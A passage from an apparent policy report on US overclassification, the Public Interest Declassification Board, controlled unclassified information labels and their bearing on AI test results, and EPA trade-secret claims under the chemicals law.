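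Leonard's estimate has the best basis, since he had watched a panel examine actual documents. But the panel sees only disputed documents, mostly ones that historical researchers have requested, so its cases aren't representative of routine decisions. Leonard also admitted that some agencies had no idea how much they classified.

The Washington Times (2004) made Haave's answer sound firmer than it was. It reported her as saying that "at least half" of what the government classifies each year should not be secret. She had said "How about if I say 50/50?" after the chairman would not accept "I don't know".

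The individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. Aftergood showed that reviewers had removed the price Iraq agreed to pay for some aluminium tubes, $17.50, from one page of a Senate report but left it on another. The Army had classified as Secret Major General Antonio Taguba's findings that guards at Abu Ghraib prison had committed criminal abuses, although the rules forbid using classification to conceal violations of law. Shays recalled learning of an inspector general's finding that about 40 percent of the military's chemical protection masks leaked. The study was classified, so for years he could not warn the troops who wore them.

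### What Thomas Kean said

Kean's often-cited estimate of overclassification exists in more than one version. Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* paraphrases him as telling reporters in July 2004 that half of the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified. At the August hearing, Shays gave no figure but said Kean's biggest surprise, as Kean had described it to him, was reading for hours and wondering why the material was classified. Barry's *9/11 Commission Chair*, a student newspaper article, quotes Kean telling a student audience in September 2021 that "at a minimum 60 percent" of the documents he saw should have been public.

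The difference between 50 and 60 percent means little, because there is no sign that Kean kept a tally or compared each document with the legal standard. He read what his investigators needed, not a representative sample of government secrets, and he read it after the attacks, when some of it was no longer sensitive. "Should have been public" is also a broader complaint than "did not need to be classified". His impression is still some evidence of overclassification, since he read far more of this material than most outsiders and had no agency to protect.

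### Wider sharing and the risk of leaks

Each additional person who reads a secret could leak it. At the hearing Dutch Ruppersberger, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted fewer secrets and fewer people with access to them, and said it was absurd for hundreds of thousands of people to have that access. His worry proved reasonable. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied from classified systems. A strict need-to-know rule would have kept most of the cables from her. That same year Congress repeated the commission's finding in the Reducing Over-Classification Act.

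Supporters of sharing had anticipated the objection. The 9/11 Commission wanted controls on each piece of data, so that people who entered the network could not see everything on it. Crowell told the House Committee on Government Reform that software could track how people used documents, which might deter leaks, and could cut off access after a set time. Shays quoted ISOO's argument that keeping harmless information in the classification system puts all classified information at greater risk.

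These replies answer part of the objection. Keeping sources out of the widely shared version limits what a leaker can expose, but an audit trail stops mass copying only if someone notices in time or the leaker fears being caught. The Manning leak is therefore a stronger argument against broad access without working controls than against the commission's full design. An agency that opens its files before adding the controls is unprotected until they are in place.

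### The commission's own records

The commission wanted its records released as fully as possible, but the government was slow to release them. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the staff monograph on "the wall," which examined barriers to sharing information, was the last of four to come out.

Two important sets of records were still classified in May 2026, according to the *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on declassification. One was a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's daily intelligence report for the White House, contained about al Qaeda and related subjects in the three years before the attacks. The other was seventeen interview records. The board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) reports that the record of the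 joint interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney was released in 2022, but that records of interviews with five senior officials were still under review on 1 September.

Ten days later, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the government released the summary and the five interviews. The interviews were with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The CIA declassified 71 President's Daily Brief items the same day, including more than 100 pages that had never been public. The board had appealed for the summary in 2022 and wrote to the President in June 2026. The release came within eleven weeks of that letter, after the National Security Council told the appeals panel to review the records. That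 timing suggests low priority caused at least some of the delay. The release did not include the commission's interviews with Bill Clinton and Al Gore, and the board said other 9/11 records still needed review.

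## The Public Interest Declassification Board, 2008 to 2026

The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which had pressed for the 9/11 records, advises the President, senior officials and Congress on classification and on opening historically valuable records. Congress created it in 2000. The President appoints five of its nine members, and the four party leaders in the House and Senate appoint one each. Members of Congress can ask the board to review particular records, but it cannot declassify them itself and can only make a recommendation to the President.

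The board also depends on the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the system the board criticises. Its director serves as the board's executive secretary, and its staff do the board's administrative work. The law lets the board hire up to twelve people of its own if it has the money. The board was still asking for stable funding in its annual report of May 2026.

### From a declassification centre to a redesign

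The board's first major report, *Improving Declassification*, came out in January 2008. According to the board's list of publications, *Recommendations and Reports*, the report covered 15 problems and proposed a remedy for each. No later report has had as much effect. President Obama put many of the proposals into Executive Order 13526 the next year, including the National Declassification Center that the Moynihan Commission had wanted. The centre coordinates reviews by different agencies, but each agency still decides whether to release its own information, which probably made the idea easier for the agencies to accept.

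Obama then asked the board to propose a "more fundamental transformation" of classification. The board consulted officials, historians, technologists and advocates of openness, and tested its early ideas on a public blog. In November 2012 it sent him 14 recommendations in *Transforming the Security Classification System*. Like the earlier inquiries, the report relied mainly on what experienced people said and included no audit of classified documents.

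### The volume of digital records

The report's newest material concerned the volume of digital records. One intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The board said this was equivalent to 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets full of text. It estimated that one full-time reviewer could review ten cabinets a year, and concluded that the agency would need two million reviewers. Because the petabyte takes 18 months to accumulate, the correct figure under these assumptions is about 1.3 million, which is also unachievable.

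An endnote also converts a petabyte into 1.2 trillion pages, about ten times too many by the agency's own rate of 112 million pages per terabyte. The corrected figure, roughly 112 billion pages, is still nearly 90 times what the whole government declassified between 1995 and 2011.

Even the corrected numbers are too high a measure of the review work, because much of an intelligence agency's data may be imagery or video, and only historically valuable records have to go through automatic declassification. The National Archives' estimate for the presidential libraries is more useful because it counts material that needs review. By that estimate, the libraries alone held the equivalent of at least five billion pages in digital form. The backlog of older records at the National Archives, which the new centre had until the end of 2013 to clear, was about 400 million pages.

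The board was writing as the 25-year rule began to cover records from the first years of widespread office computing. Records from 1988 came due at the start of 2013. Some files were in formats that current machines could no longer read, so the public could lose the record altogether after a long delay.

### Why reviewers default to secrecy

Declassification reviewers typically read a document line by line, looking for anything their agency still wants to protect. If other agencies have a stake in the information, the document then goes to each of them in turn, with little pressure to hurry. Agencies rarely shared their guidance on what could be released, because they feared losing control of their information. As a result, reviewers sent documents to other agencies unnecessarily and sometimes failed to send ones they should have.

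The Public Interest Declassification Board found that declassification reviewers tried to avoid all risk, although the executive order did not require that. Reviewers routinely kept information secret without considering whether its release would do harm. Their agencies saw declassification as a historical exercise with little bearing on current work and gave it few resources. ISOO later attributed the same caution to the agencies' guidance.

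People who classified new documents had similar reasons for caution. The board called predicting the damage from a leak "more art than science", and said that classifiers who could not tell Confidential from Secret information chose the higher level. Like the 9/11 Commission before it, the board thought their incentives favoured classification.

In the board's most striking example, key information about the negotiations that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was still classified fifty years later, although much of it was available from sources outside the government. The information belonged to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including where they were stored. A separate nuclear statute governs this category, so the 25-year rule does not apply, and the Energy and Defense Departments both help decide whether to release it.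 The board wanted a process for reviewing the old material systematically, because none existed.

### Two levels instead of three

The board proposed to keep Top Secret and replace Secret and Confidential with a single lower level. In practice, agencies already had only two grades of protection and kept Confidential information on Secret systems. Britain was developing its own two-level model. The change would have mattered most at the State Department, which made 61 percent of its original classification decisions at the Confidential level in 2011. Diplomatic conversations were usually classified at that level.

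The board also believed that two levels "may lead to less classification overall". The Moynihan Commission had found no evidence for this, because officials choose a level only after they have decided to classify. The board had no new evidence, but argued that agencies would have to rewrite their classification guides to fit the new levels, which would push them to reconsider which information needed protection at all. Each guide would name a specific consequence of releasing the information and the harm that could come from failing to share it. The board warned against simply merging Secret and Confidential, and expected much more information to stay unclassified.

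On this account, any reduction would come from rewriting the guides, which agencies could do while keeping three levels, so the earlier commission's doubt remains. The plan also needed agencies to cooperate, and several had responded negatively to the recommendations. The board's chair, Nancy Soderberg, told Obama that she saw "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem".

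Because of that resistance, the board's first recommendation was a steering committee led from the White House. The President would choose its chair and give the chair specific powers. The committee would set deadlines for the agencies and report their failures to the President.

Other proposals dealt more directly with the incentives the board had described:

- **Safe harbour.** Agencies would protect classifiers who carefully weighed the risks and decided in good faith to use a lower level or not to classify. Some agencies already did this.
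- **Short-term secrets.** Officials would mark information about a particular operation or event when they created it, and it would become public afterwards without any review. The ceasefire in the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, could have released some of the war's operational records.
- **Shared guidance.** An agency that refused to share its declassification guidance would lose its right to review its information in other agencies' archival records.

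The short-term marking is the only one of these proposals that could keep up with the volume of digital records, because it would declassify them without a reviewer. It works only for information whose sensitivity clearly ends with an event, so it would do little to declassify information about intelligence sources.

### Priorities, and someone in charge

The board's 2014 report, *Setting Priorities*, asked the government to decide centrally which topics agencies should review first, starting with the historically significant records that the public most wanted. Members of the public had suggested more than 150 topics through the board's blog. Larry Combest had argued for something similar in 1997.

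In May 2020 the board published *A Vision for the Digital Age*. Because progress had been so slow, the board now wanted one official, an "executive agent", with the authority to design and introduce a new system built around modern technology. In *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System*, the Federation of American Scientists liked that idea but objected that the board had surrounded the official with an executive committee of agency leaders. Appointing one person was meant to get past disagreements among agencies, and a committee could bring them back. The board also did not estimate the cost or say which agency should request the money.

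The federation's larger objection was that efficiency was the wrong target. People inside and outside government disagreed about whether some information, such as the number of American troops in Afghanistan, should be secret at all, and the board had proposed no way to settle such disputes. This criticism seems right. Faster processing helps release information that no longer needs to be secret, but not information that remains classified because the standard is too broad. The 2012 report had at least proposed changing how officials decide what to classify.

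### What the government adopted

The declassification centre is the clearest success. Several agencies have also tried the kind of software the board wanted, as the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) describes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency replaced 65 classification guides with one, which is close to what the board had asked every agency to do.

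The government never adopted the two-level system. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) still listed three levels in August 2025, and Executive Order 13526 was still in force. In June 2022 the National Security Council's staff began trying to overhaul how agencies handle classified and controlled unclassified information, and the board sent the President a letter on reforming the executive order in October 2023. Talks continued through 2024, and officials identified some improvements but issued no new policy. ISOO's director told President Trump in 2025 that his office was working with the council's staff on further changes.

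The board's blog posts from August to November 2026 mention no replacement for the order, which is now almost 17 years old. Presidents have received plenty of advice about overclassification, but that September Lauren Harper called it one of the least addressed failures of modern government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

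### ISOO's inspections in 2024

ISOO inspected five agencies on site in fiscal year 2024. It separately reviewed nine classification guides from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found only one without a fault. Some faults were formal. Two guides lacked a signature or did not properly name the responsible official, and one did not properly specify when secrecy would end. Two others failed to give a level for each item. The most worrying faults were in three guides that gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user.

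The inspectors also examined 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them, or about 55. The faults that the Information Security Oversight Office names are marking faults. Most often, a document cited "multiple sources" without listing them. Others gave the wrong duration for the secrecy, or incorrectly filled in the lines for who had classified the document and what source they had used. A document with any of these faults may still contain information that needs to be secret, so the 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification.

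Some of the faults are still relevant to overclassification. Without a list of sources, it is hard to trace a marking back to the original decision and check it. A wrong duration can keep information secret for too long, though ISOO did not say how many durations were wrong or in which direction. The inspectors also checked whether documents were over- or underclassified, but ISOO published no separate figure for this. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and the inspectors struggled to find documents to review. The 34 percent figure therefore can't represent the large intelligence agencies or the government as a whole.

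At one agency, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used the classification guide or even knew it existed. Four officials there had authority to create new secrets, but none had made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. Across the government, 1,661 people held that authority, about 200 fewer than in 2017, and ISOO thought many of them did not need it. The executive order requires agencies to cut off access to classified systems for people who miss required training, but only one of the agencies whose training ISOO reviewed was actively doing so.

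### What classification costs

ISOO's fiscal 2024 report gives no total cost to compare with the $18.39 billion reported for 2017. It does give what agencies said they spent on one item, investigating people for security clearances:

| Fiscal year | Reported spending on clearance investigations |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | about $714 million |
| 2023 | about $300 million |
| 2024 | just over $983 million |

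It is hard to believe that spending on this scale fell by four-fifths in two years and then more than tripled. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the swings reflected changes in spending or different ways of accounting for it, and said its cost data overall were too erratic to support reliable conclusions. Seven years after the 2017 total, the government could not say with any confidence whether secrecy was becoming cheaper or more expensive.

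### The board in 2025 and 2026

The board's chair, Mary DeRosa, and two other members resigned at the end of 2024. Five members, one of them reappointed, took their seats between January and May 2025, with Mark Angelson as chair. The board made overclassification and the lack of common standards its priorities for the year. It held eight private sessions, and agencies demonstrated new tools for classification and declassification at several of them. A government shutdown prevented the board from meeting in October and November.

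The board also put more effort into working with Congress. Several members asked it for recommendations on particular records. The shutdown delayed a public meeting at the Capitol until January 2026. The board held another there in July and reviewed it the following month, according to *PIDB Executive Session held on August 26, 2026* (Clark, 2026).

The Public Interest Declassification Board followed its own 2014 advice about setting priorities when it worked on the 9/11 records. The 9/11 Commission had consulted a large number of the President's daily intelligence briefs, and reviewing them all would have meant a lot of work for several agencies. The board instead asked for the commission's short summary, which researchers could use to decide which briefs to request. The board deserves some of the credit for the summary's release in September 2026, but the 25th anniversary of the attacks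 and strong interest in Congress also helped, and few old records have either advantage.

Five days after the release, the members met to discuss next steps on the 9/11 records and to set priorities for 2027, according to a post on the board's blog, *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026* (brogers, 2026). At the latest reported session, they discussed requests from Congress and an Air Force project to automate classification management (brogers, 2026, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*). Both posts list the subjects discussed but give no conclusions, so the public cannot tell from them what the board intends to recommend.

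## Labels on unclassified information

Agencies also restrict a great deal of unclassified information. Some of it needs protection, such as tax returns, the names of informants and the weak points of a power grid. Statutes such as the Privacy Act cover part of it. Agencies created their own rules and labels for the rest, because for decades no executive order dealt with the subject.

In 1971 a House subcommittee counted 62 labels on unclassified information, none of them expressly authorised by statute or executive order. *Rethinking Classification* reports that the Moynihan Commission later surveyed agencies by questionnaire and found at least 52 labels, about 40 of them at agencies that also classify information. They included "For Official Use Only", "Limited Official Use" and "Sensitive But Unclassified". The commission's figure is a minimum based on agencies' own answers, so the drop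 from 62 doesn't prove that the practice had declined.

Suppose an engineer at a federal agency finds cracks in a dam and writes a memo about them. If the subject isn't already classified, only an official with written authority can classify the memo, and that official must justify the secrecy and say when it will end. Engineers usually needed nobody's permission to mark such a memo "For Official Use Only", and they didn't have to say when the restriction would end.

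The commission found that almost any employee could restrict information in this way, with little oversight. Some agencies protected fairly narrow categories, such as particular aspects of atomic energy defence programmes. Others protected anything whose release might have an "adverse effect upon the national interest", which could cover many documents that were merely embarrassing.

### How weak labels led to more classification

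Some officials admitted to the Moynihan Commission that distrust of other agencies had led them to classify material that didn't qualify. The classification system had clearer rules and gave more protection than the labels for unclassified information. An official who had to send the dam memo to three other departments might stamp it Confidential just to make sure the recipients locked it up.

People have little reason to falsely admit to breaking the rules, so the practice was probably real. But the commission didn't count the documents involved, and nobody knows how much the practice added to overclassification.

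The lack of a common standard also caused trouble with allies. The United States had agreed to protect some foreign governments' information at least as well as those governments did. Without a clear level of protection for sensitive unclassified papers, agencies had to treat much unclassified foreign information as if it were classified, and pay for the security. Staff also sometimes mistook the labels on American documents for a fourth level of classification.

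The government had already failed once to create a common category. In 1986 officials feared that adversaries could piece together sensitive technology from unclassified databases, a fear similar to the one Larry Combest later had about declassified archives. The officials proposed a new category of sensitive but unclassified information, but quickly dropped it after an outcry about government control of commercial databases. A decade later the Moynihan Commission recommended only that the executive branch examine whether it could solve the problem.

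### The 2010 order

The government had a stronger reason to act after the terrorist attacks of 2001, because agencies wanted to share more unclassified information as well as protect it. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum on "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) in May 2008, and President Obama replaced it with Executive Order 13556 in November 2010. The preamble to *Executive Order 13556* (2010), printed in the Federal Register, attributed inconsistent marking and needless limits on sharing to an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of agency rules. It also said that agencies often hid these rules from the public.

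Under the order, an agency may control unclassified information only if the information falls into a category on the National Archives' public registry. Each category needs a basis in a law, regulation or government-wide policy. If there is significant doubt about whether information should be CUI, the agency must not designate it. The label does not affect whether an agency must release a record under FOIA or give it to Congress or a court.

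The National Archives can settle conflicts between categories in the registry and choose the markings, but one clause prevents it from rejecting a category that has the required basis. A memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget is enough, because it counts as government-wide policy, so the executive branch can authorise a new category without asking Congress. In practice, the registry lists restrictions publicly but does little to filter them.

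The detailed regulation took another six years. The National Archives (2016) brought it into effect on 14 November 2016 and applied it to agencies and to outside organisations that handle CUI for them. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) has sections on removing controls, on challenging a designation and on older material that still carries the previous labels.

Under a September 2026 notice (ISOO 2026), agencies must give all CUI a specific date or event at which control ends, and have procedures for lifting controls promptly when information no longer needs them. They must also handle challenges to a label and tell everyone authorised to hold the information what they decided. The notice sets no maximum term and contains nothing like automatic declassification at 25 years.

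| | Classification | Labels before 2010 | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Mainly an executive order | Often no statute or order | A law, regulation or government-wide policy |
| Test | Damage to national security | Varied by agency | Information fits a listed category |
| Who can apply it | Officials with written authority, and cleared staff who repeat their decisions | Almost any employee | The order doesn't limit it to named officials |
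| When it ends | A set date or event, normally within 25 years | Usually no set date | A set date or event, with no general maximum |

### What the registry contains

The National Archives lists 126 categories, including nine provisional ones. They range from narrow subjects, such as Ammonium Nitrate, Federal Grand Jury, Historic Properties and Pesticide Producer Survey, to much broader ones, such as General Law Enforcement, General Privacy and General Proprietary Business Information. The total isn't comparable with the 62 markings of 1971, because each category is a subject, and documents on many different subjects now carry the same basic mark.

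The list of CUI categories has mostly grown. The change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists 24 additions between April 2017 and April 2020, counting subcategories that later became categories, and no deletions. All nine provisional categories were added on one day in September 2018. Several overlap with established ones, as "Physical Security - Homeland" does with "Physical Security". Where categories overlap, agencies must still follow the requirements of the established one.

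### Slow progress

ISOO told agencies to have a CUI policy by the end of 2020, and to have physical and computer safeguards in place a year later. The Information Security Oversight Office reported how far 82 departments and agencies said they had got by the end of fiscal year 2024:

| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical safeguards | 51% | 44% | 5% |
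| Safeguards for information systems | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The large departments, including Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security, had mostly finished their policies. The National Archives, which is responsible for the programme, expected to finish its own in January 2026. The Interior Department expected its physical safeguards to be ready in September 2031.

ISOO partly blamed the pandemic. It also blamed the White House's fruitless 2022 review of secrecy rules, because many agencies slowed or stopped their CUI work while waiting to see whether a new order would replace the old one.

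Aftergood (2020) reported that in December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, asked the White House to rescind President Obama's CUI order. The order stayed in force, but four years later the director's office still had no CUI policy and expected to complete one at the end of 2029, 19 years after Obama signed the order.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In a September 2026 notice, ISOO cancelled the missed deadlines and set no new ones, saying that the order already requires every agency to have a programme. Each agency must appoint a senior official and a programme manager, train its staff and inspect itself at least once a year. In a post about a companion notice, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they can waive the rules in only three narrow situations. Two involve marking documents inside the agency, and the third covers urgent circumstances.

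The government has also been trying to write one set of CUI rules for contractors. The first proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register in January 2025 under a case number from 2017. Officials revised it in June 2026. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that, according to procurement lawyers, the final version could arrive by the end of the year.

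Under the revised proposal, agencies would list the CUI involved in each contract on a standard form. Contractors would have to protect only what is on the form, with separate procedures for information that an agency had failed to mark or had marked wrongly, according to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). They would have 72 hours to report a breach, up from eight in the first proposal. The Defense Department already has its own CUI rules for contractors, but in July 2026 it indefinitely paused a plan to make more contractors pass an outside security assessment.

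The form responds to a real problem. An industry source told Starks that many contractors, despite their best efforts, are unsure what counts as CUI, and that agencies don't always mark it clearly. But the form wouldn't discourage agencies from listing too much. A contractor that failed to meet the security standards could face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, but the proposal's reported terms include no penalty for an agency that lists harmless information. The 9/11 Commission found the same imbalance in classification.

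### Does a single label make overuse easier?

One complaint about CUI is that a single, official-looking label is easier to overuse than a jumble of doubtful ones. The design gives some grounds for this worry, because staff don't have to show that disclosure would do harm, and the broadest categories could cover a large share of an agency's ordinary paperwork.

ISOO's recent language may make things worse. ISOO explains on its notices page that it now issues guidance on classified information and CUI in a single series because both have "national security implications". That description does not fit student records or historic properties well, and it could encourage staff to treat CUI as a fourth classification level, the same mistake people once made with the old labels.

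Still, nobody has shown that agencies restrict more unclassified information than they did before 2010. ISOO's annual report tracks policies and safeguards but doesn't count documents marked as CUI. ISOO's 2024 inspections looked at classified documents and included no comparable check of CUI markings. The complaint is a reasonable prediction but has little evidence behind it without a sample of CUI documents from before and after the change.

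The main reply is that the old disorder was worse. When the registry opened, the Center for Effective Government, which campaigned for open government, welcomed it in *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded* as a step towards fixing a system in which agencies claimed "pseudo-secrecy" with little oversight. The group gave unjustified "For Official Use Only" labels as an example. Someone who doubts a restriction can now look up the category and the rule behind it, which was often impossible before.

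The reply is the stronger argument about the rules themselves, but it is weaker as a description of what happened. Half the agencies had not completed a CUI policy 14 years after the order, and some of them presumably still use their old labels. It is also unclear whether CUI has reduced the spillover into classification. Only 41 percent of agencies had completed their computer safeguards, so an official could still reasonably doubt that another agency would protect an unclassified document.

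### What this means for a label on AI information

The registry has no category for AI. An agency that holds an AI developer's test results would have to fit them into existing categories. General Proprietary Business Information could cover the company's commercial secrets, Information Systems Vulnerability Information could cover some security flaws a model had found in software, and Export Controlled could cover some technical details. An agency's own finding that a developer had tested its model badly would fit less easily.

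An AI category would be easy to create. The Office of Management and Budget could provide the basis for it in a memorandum, and the National Archives would have no power to refuse. Agency staff could then use the label without showing that disclosure would do harm, and probably no one would count how often they used it. They would have to set an end date, but it could be many years away, so details of a model could stay labeled long after its developer had replaced it.

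The spillover could also recur with AI test results, which may have to pass between civilian agencies, intelligence agencies and companies. If officials don't trust all of them to protect unclassified files, they will have the same reason to classify the files that officials gave the Moynihan Commission.

The most useful protection for the public is the rule that an agency can't withhold a record under FOIA just because it has a CUI label. To withhold an AI test report, an agency would still need one of FOIA's nine exemptions. For information from a developer, that would often be Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information.

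## Trade secret claims made to a regulator: the US chemicals record

When an agency withholds an AI developer's test report under Exemption 4, it usually starts from the company's claim that the contents are confidential. American chemicals regulation is probably the closest precedent. For decades, companies have sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about possible hazards and marked the parts they wanted to keep from the public.

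The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires companies to notify EPA before they manufacture a new chemical and to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Companies can claim parts of what they file as confidential business information (CBI), which EPA must then protect. The main exception is for health and safety studies, but EPA and the industry have long disagreed about how much it covers, especially whether it includes the chemical's name.

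### How a claim worked before 2016

A company's notice to EPA for a new solvent might include its chemical identity, the plant that would make it and a study of its effects on rats. In *Worse than we thought*, Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, writes that in many cases the company only had to tick a box to make any of this confidential. Denison was summarising a study that Hampshire Research Associates did for EPA in 1992. The company usually gave no reasons unless EPA asked, and the confidentiality claim had no end date.

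Removing the label took much more work. EPA staff had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them, and ask it to agree to release the information. If it refused, they had to persuade EPA's lawyers to issue a formal denial, send it by certified mail, and wait 30 days while the company decided whether to go to court.

The penalties were just as uneven. An EPA employee who wrongly disclosed information claimed as confidential could face criminal charges, even if it had never qualified for protection, while a company faced no penalty for a false claim. The 9/11 Commission later described the same imbalance in classification, but here the companies applying the label also had a commercial interest in it.

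The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1994 that EPA protected these files as strictly as the government protects Secret information. The report, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, describes staff discussing chemicals in secure rooms, locking up meeting notes and wiping computers after use. Other EPA offices rarely tried to use the data because getting clearances was so much trouble.

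State officials generally couldn't see the data. When Illinois regulators got access for a study, with the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, they identified highly toxic substances that belonged in local emergency plans. They also found companies that had apparently given information to EPA but failed to give it to the state as required, according to a 2005 GAO report.

### What EPA found when it checked

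EPA told GAO in 2005 that about 95 percent of new-chemical notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. That figure doesn't show how much of each notice was secret, and companies have their strongest reasons for secrecy before a product reaches the market. The Hampshire figures for hazard information are more troubling. Companies had made claims in more than 20 percent of health and safety studies and more than 25 percent of substantial risk notices.

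EPA began checking trade secret claims systematically in August 1990. Between September 1990 and May 1991, it reviewed 351 health and safety studies and challenged the claims in 77 of them, and the companies amended their claims in all 77 cases. By September 1992, companies had amended or withdrawn more than 600 claims after EPA asked about them.

These results show that many claims were too broad, but they don't give a reliable failure rate. The 77 studies are 22 percent of the 351 that EPA reviewed, and GAO doesn't say how many of the 351 contained claims. If few of the other studies did, nearly every claim failed. But some companies only narrowed their claims, and others may have given up a legitimate secret because defending it wasn't worth the effort.

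Some of the claims are hard to defend. One company filed a draft study of workers' exposure to chemicals and claimed its own name, the union's name, the plant sites and the chemicals as confidential. It had already given the study to the union, and all the relevant information was public. Another company hid its name and its chemical in a substantial risk notice because the health effect was "highly unusual" and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". Avoiding public concern has little to do with protecting a trade secret.

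### Why EPA rarely checked

EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that inappropriate claims were an extensive problem, but they didn't expect to review more of them because they lacked the resources. By 2005 EPA was challenging about 14 claims a year, mostly in health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims. EPA had no figures on how many other claims were unjustified, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* still described the extent of the problem as unknown in 2013.

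Money was only part of the explanation. The Environmental Defense Fund quotes a 2010 conclusion by EPA's inspector general that the agency's procedures were "predisposed to protect industry information".

EPA changed course that year without waiting for a new law. It planned to review more than 22,000 old cases in which a company had hidden a chemical's identity and the file might contain a health and safety study, according to EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*. PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information* later reported that since 2009 EPA had released 577 chemical identities and had opened more than 1,000 studies or made them easier to obtain. The old law had made checking companies' claims slow, but EPA could check far more of them when its leaders made this a priority.

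### The industry's case

Chemical companies object that a rival can learn a lot from a chemical's name. Duvall (2018) opposed EPA's policy of disclosing chemical identities in health and safety studies, arguing that these identities are among the industry's most valuable intellectual property and often can't be patented. A competitor that learns what is in a product may be able to copy it without paying for the research. Duvall also thought disclosure could discourage companies from developing new chemicals, including safer ones, and push jobs abroad.

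How sensitive a chemical's identity is also depends on timing. One industry representative told EPA in the early 1990s that naming a chemical before it goes on sale could show competitors where a company's research was heading and how far it had progressed. EPA accepted that such information was sensitive and said it was concentrating on chemicals already cleared for sale.

Disclosure could also reduce what the regulator learns. A manufacturer must file a notice for a new chemical, but it can choose to make the chemical elsewhere or not develop it at all. EPA has relied heavily on companies to test older chemicals voluntarily, and they might test less if their rivals could read the results.

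The evidence on how much rivals learn from filings is mixed. In 1999 GAO found that specialists in competitive intelligence, who study rival firms, held a wide range of views. They generally agreed that they needed several sources to build a reliable picture of a competitor. That weakens the case for hiding everything in a filing, but a chemical's exact identity may be the one fact a rival still needs.

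All 12 industry commentators doubted the Hampshire study's conclusions, but most accepted that companies made improper claims. When EPA (1994) proposed requiring proof at filing and letting claims expire, the industry strongly opposed the rule and EPA never finalised it, according to *TSCA §14*, a legal commentary. By 2005, industry representatives told GAO they could accept having to renew claims if the deadline came after five years or more.

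### What Congress changed in 2016

GAO had suggested in 1994 that Congress require proof at filing, limit how long claims last and let states see the files. Congress did all three in the Lautenberg Act, which amended the chemicals law on 22 June 2016. For the solvent company, a claim that isn't exempt now works like this:

1. **Proof.** The company explains why the information needs protection when it files the claim.
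2. **Review.** EPA has 90 days to decide. It must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is already on sale, and a representative sample of at least 25 percent of other claims.
3. **Denial.** If EPA rejects a claim, it gives written reasons and at least 30 days' notice before releasing the information. The company can challenge the decision in a federal district court.
4. **Expiry.** Protection ends after ten years unless the company asks for an extension at least 30 days beforehand and proves its case again. An extension can last up to ten more years.

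Under the amendments, state governments can also see confidential information, and so can health professionals who need it, for example to treat a patient. They must agree to protect it, though the rules are looser in emergencies.

According to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the ten-year expiry period for a chemical's identity runs from the first approved claim, so a company can't restart the period by filing another document about the same chemical.

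Exempt claims, which need no proof and never expire, are the largest gap. They include claims to hide a chemical's identity before it goes on sale. The Environmental Defense Fund argued in court that companies should have to justify these claims once the chemical was on the market. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected that argument and upheld EPA's narrower definition of a health and safety study.

The same court agreed with the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, on a different problem with EPA's rule, which could have exposed a manufacturer's secret because of an importer's filing. The importer may know a chemical only by a reference number, so it can't justify keeping the chemical's identity secret.

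### What the reviews show

Requiring companies to justify their secrecy claims at filing didn't work well at first. Schwarz and Denison (2018), also at the Environmental Defense Fund, requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and reported that EPA was routinely accepting claims without adequate support. EPA published its first set of decisions about three and a half years after the law passed.

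The table uses the 2025 and January 2021 versions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* and the 2019 figures in National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Decisions up to | Approved in full | Denied | Denied in part | Share denied at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 15, including 10 awaiting possible appeal | 34 | 9% |
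| January 2021 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 44% |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 39% |

By April 2025 companies had also withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases.

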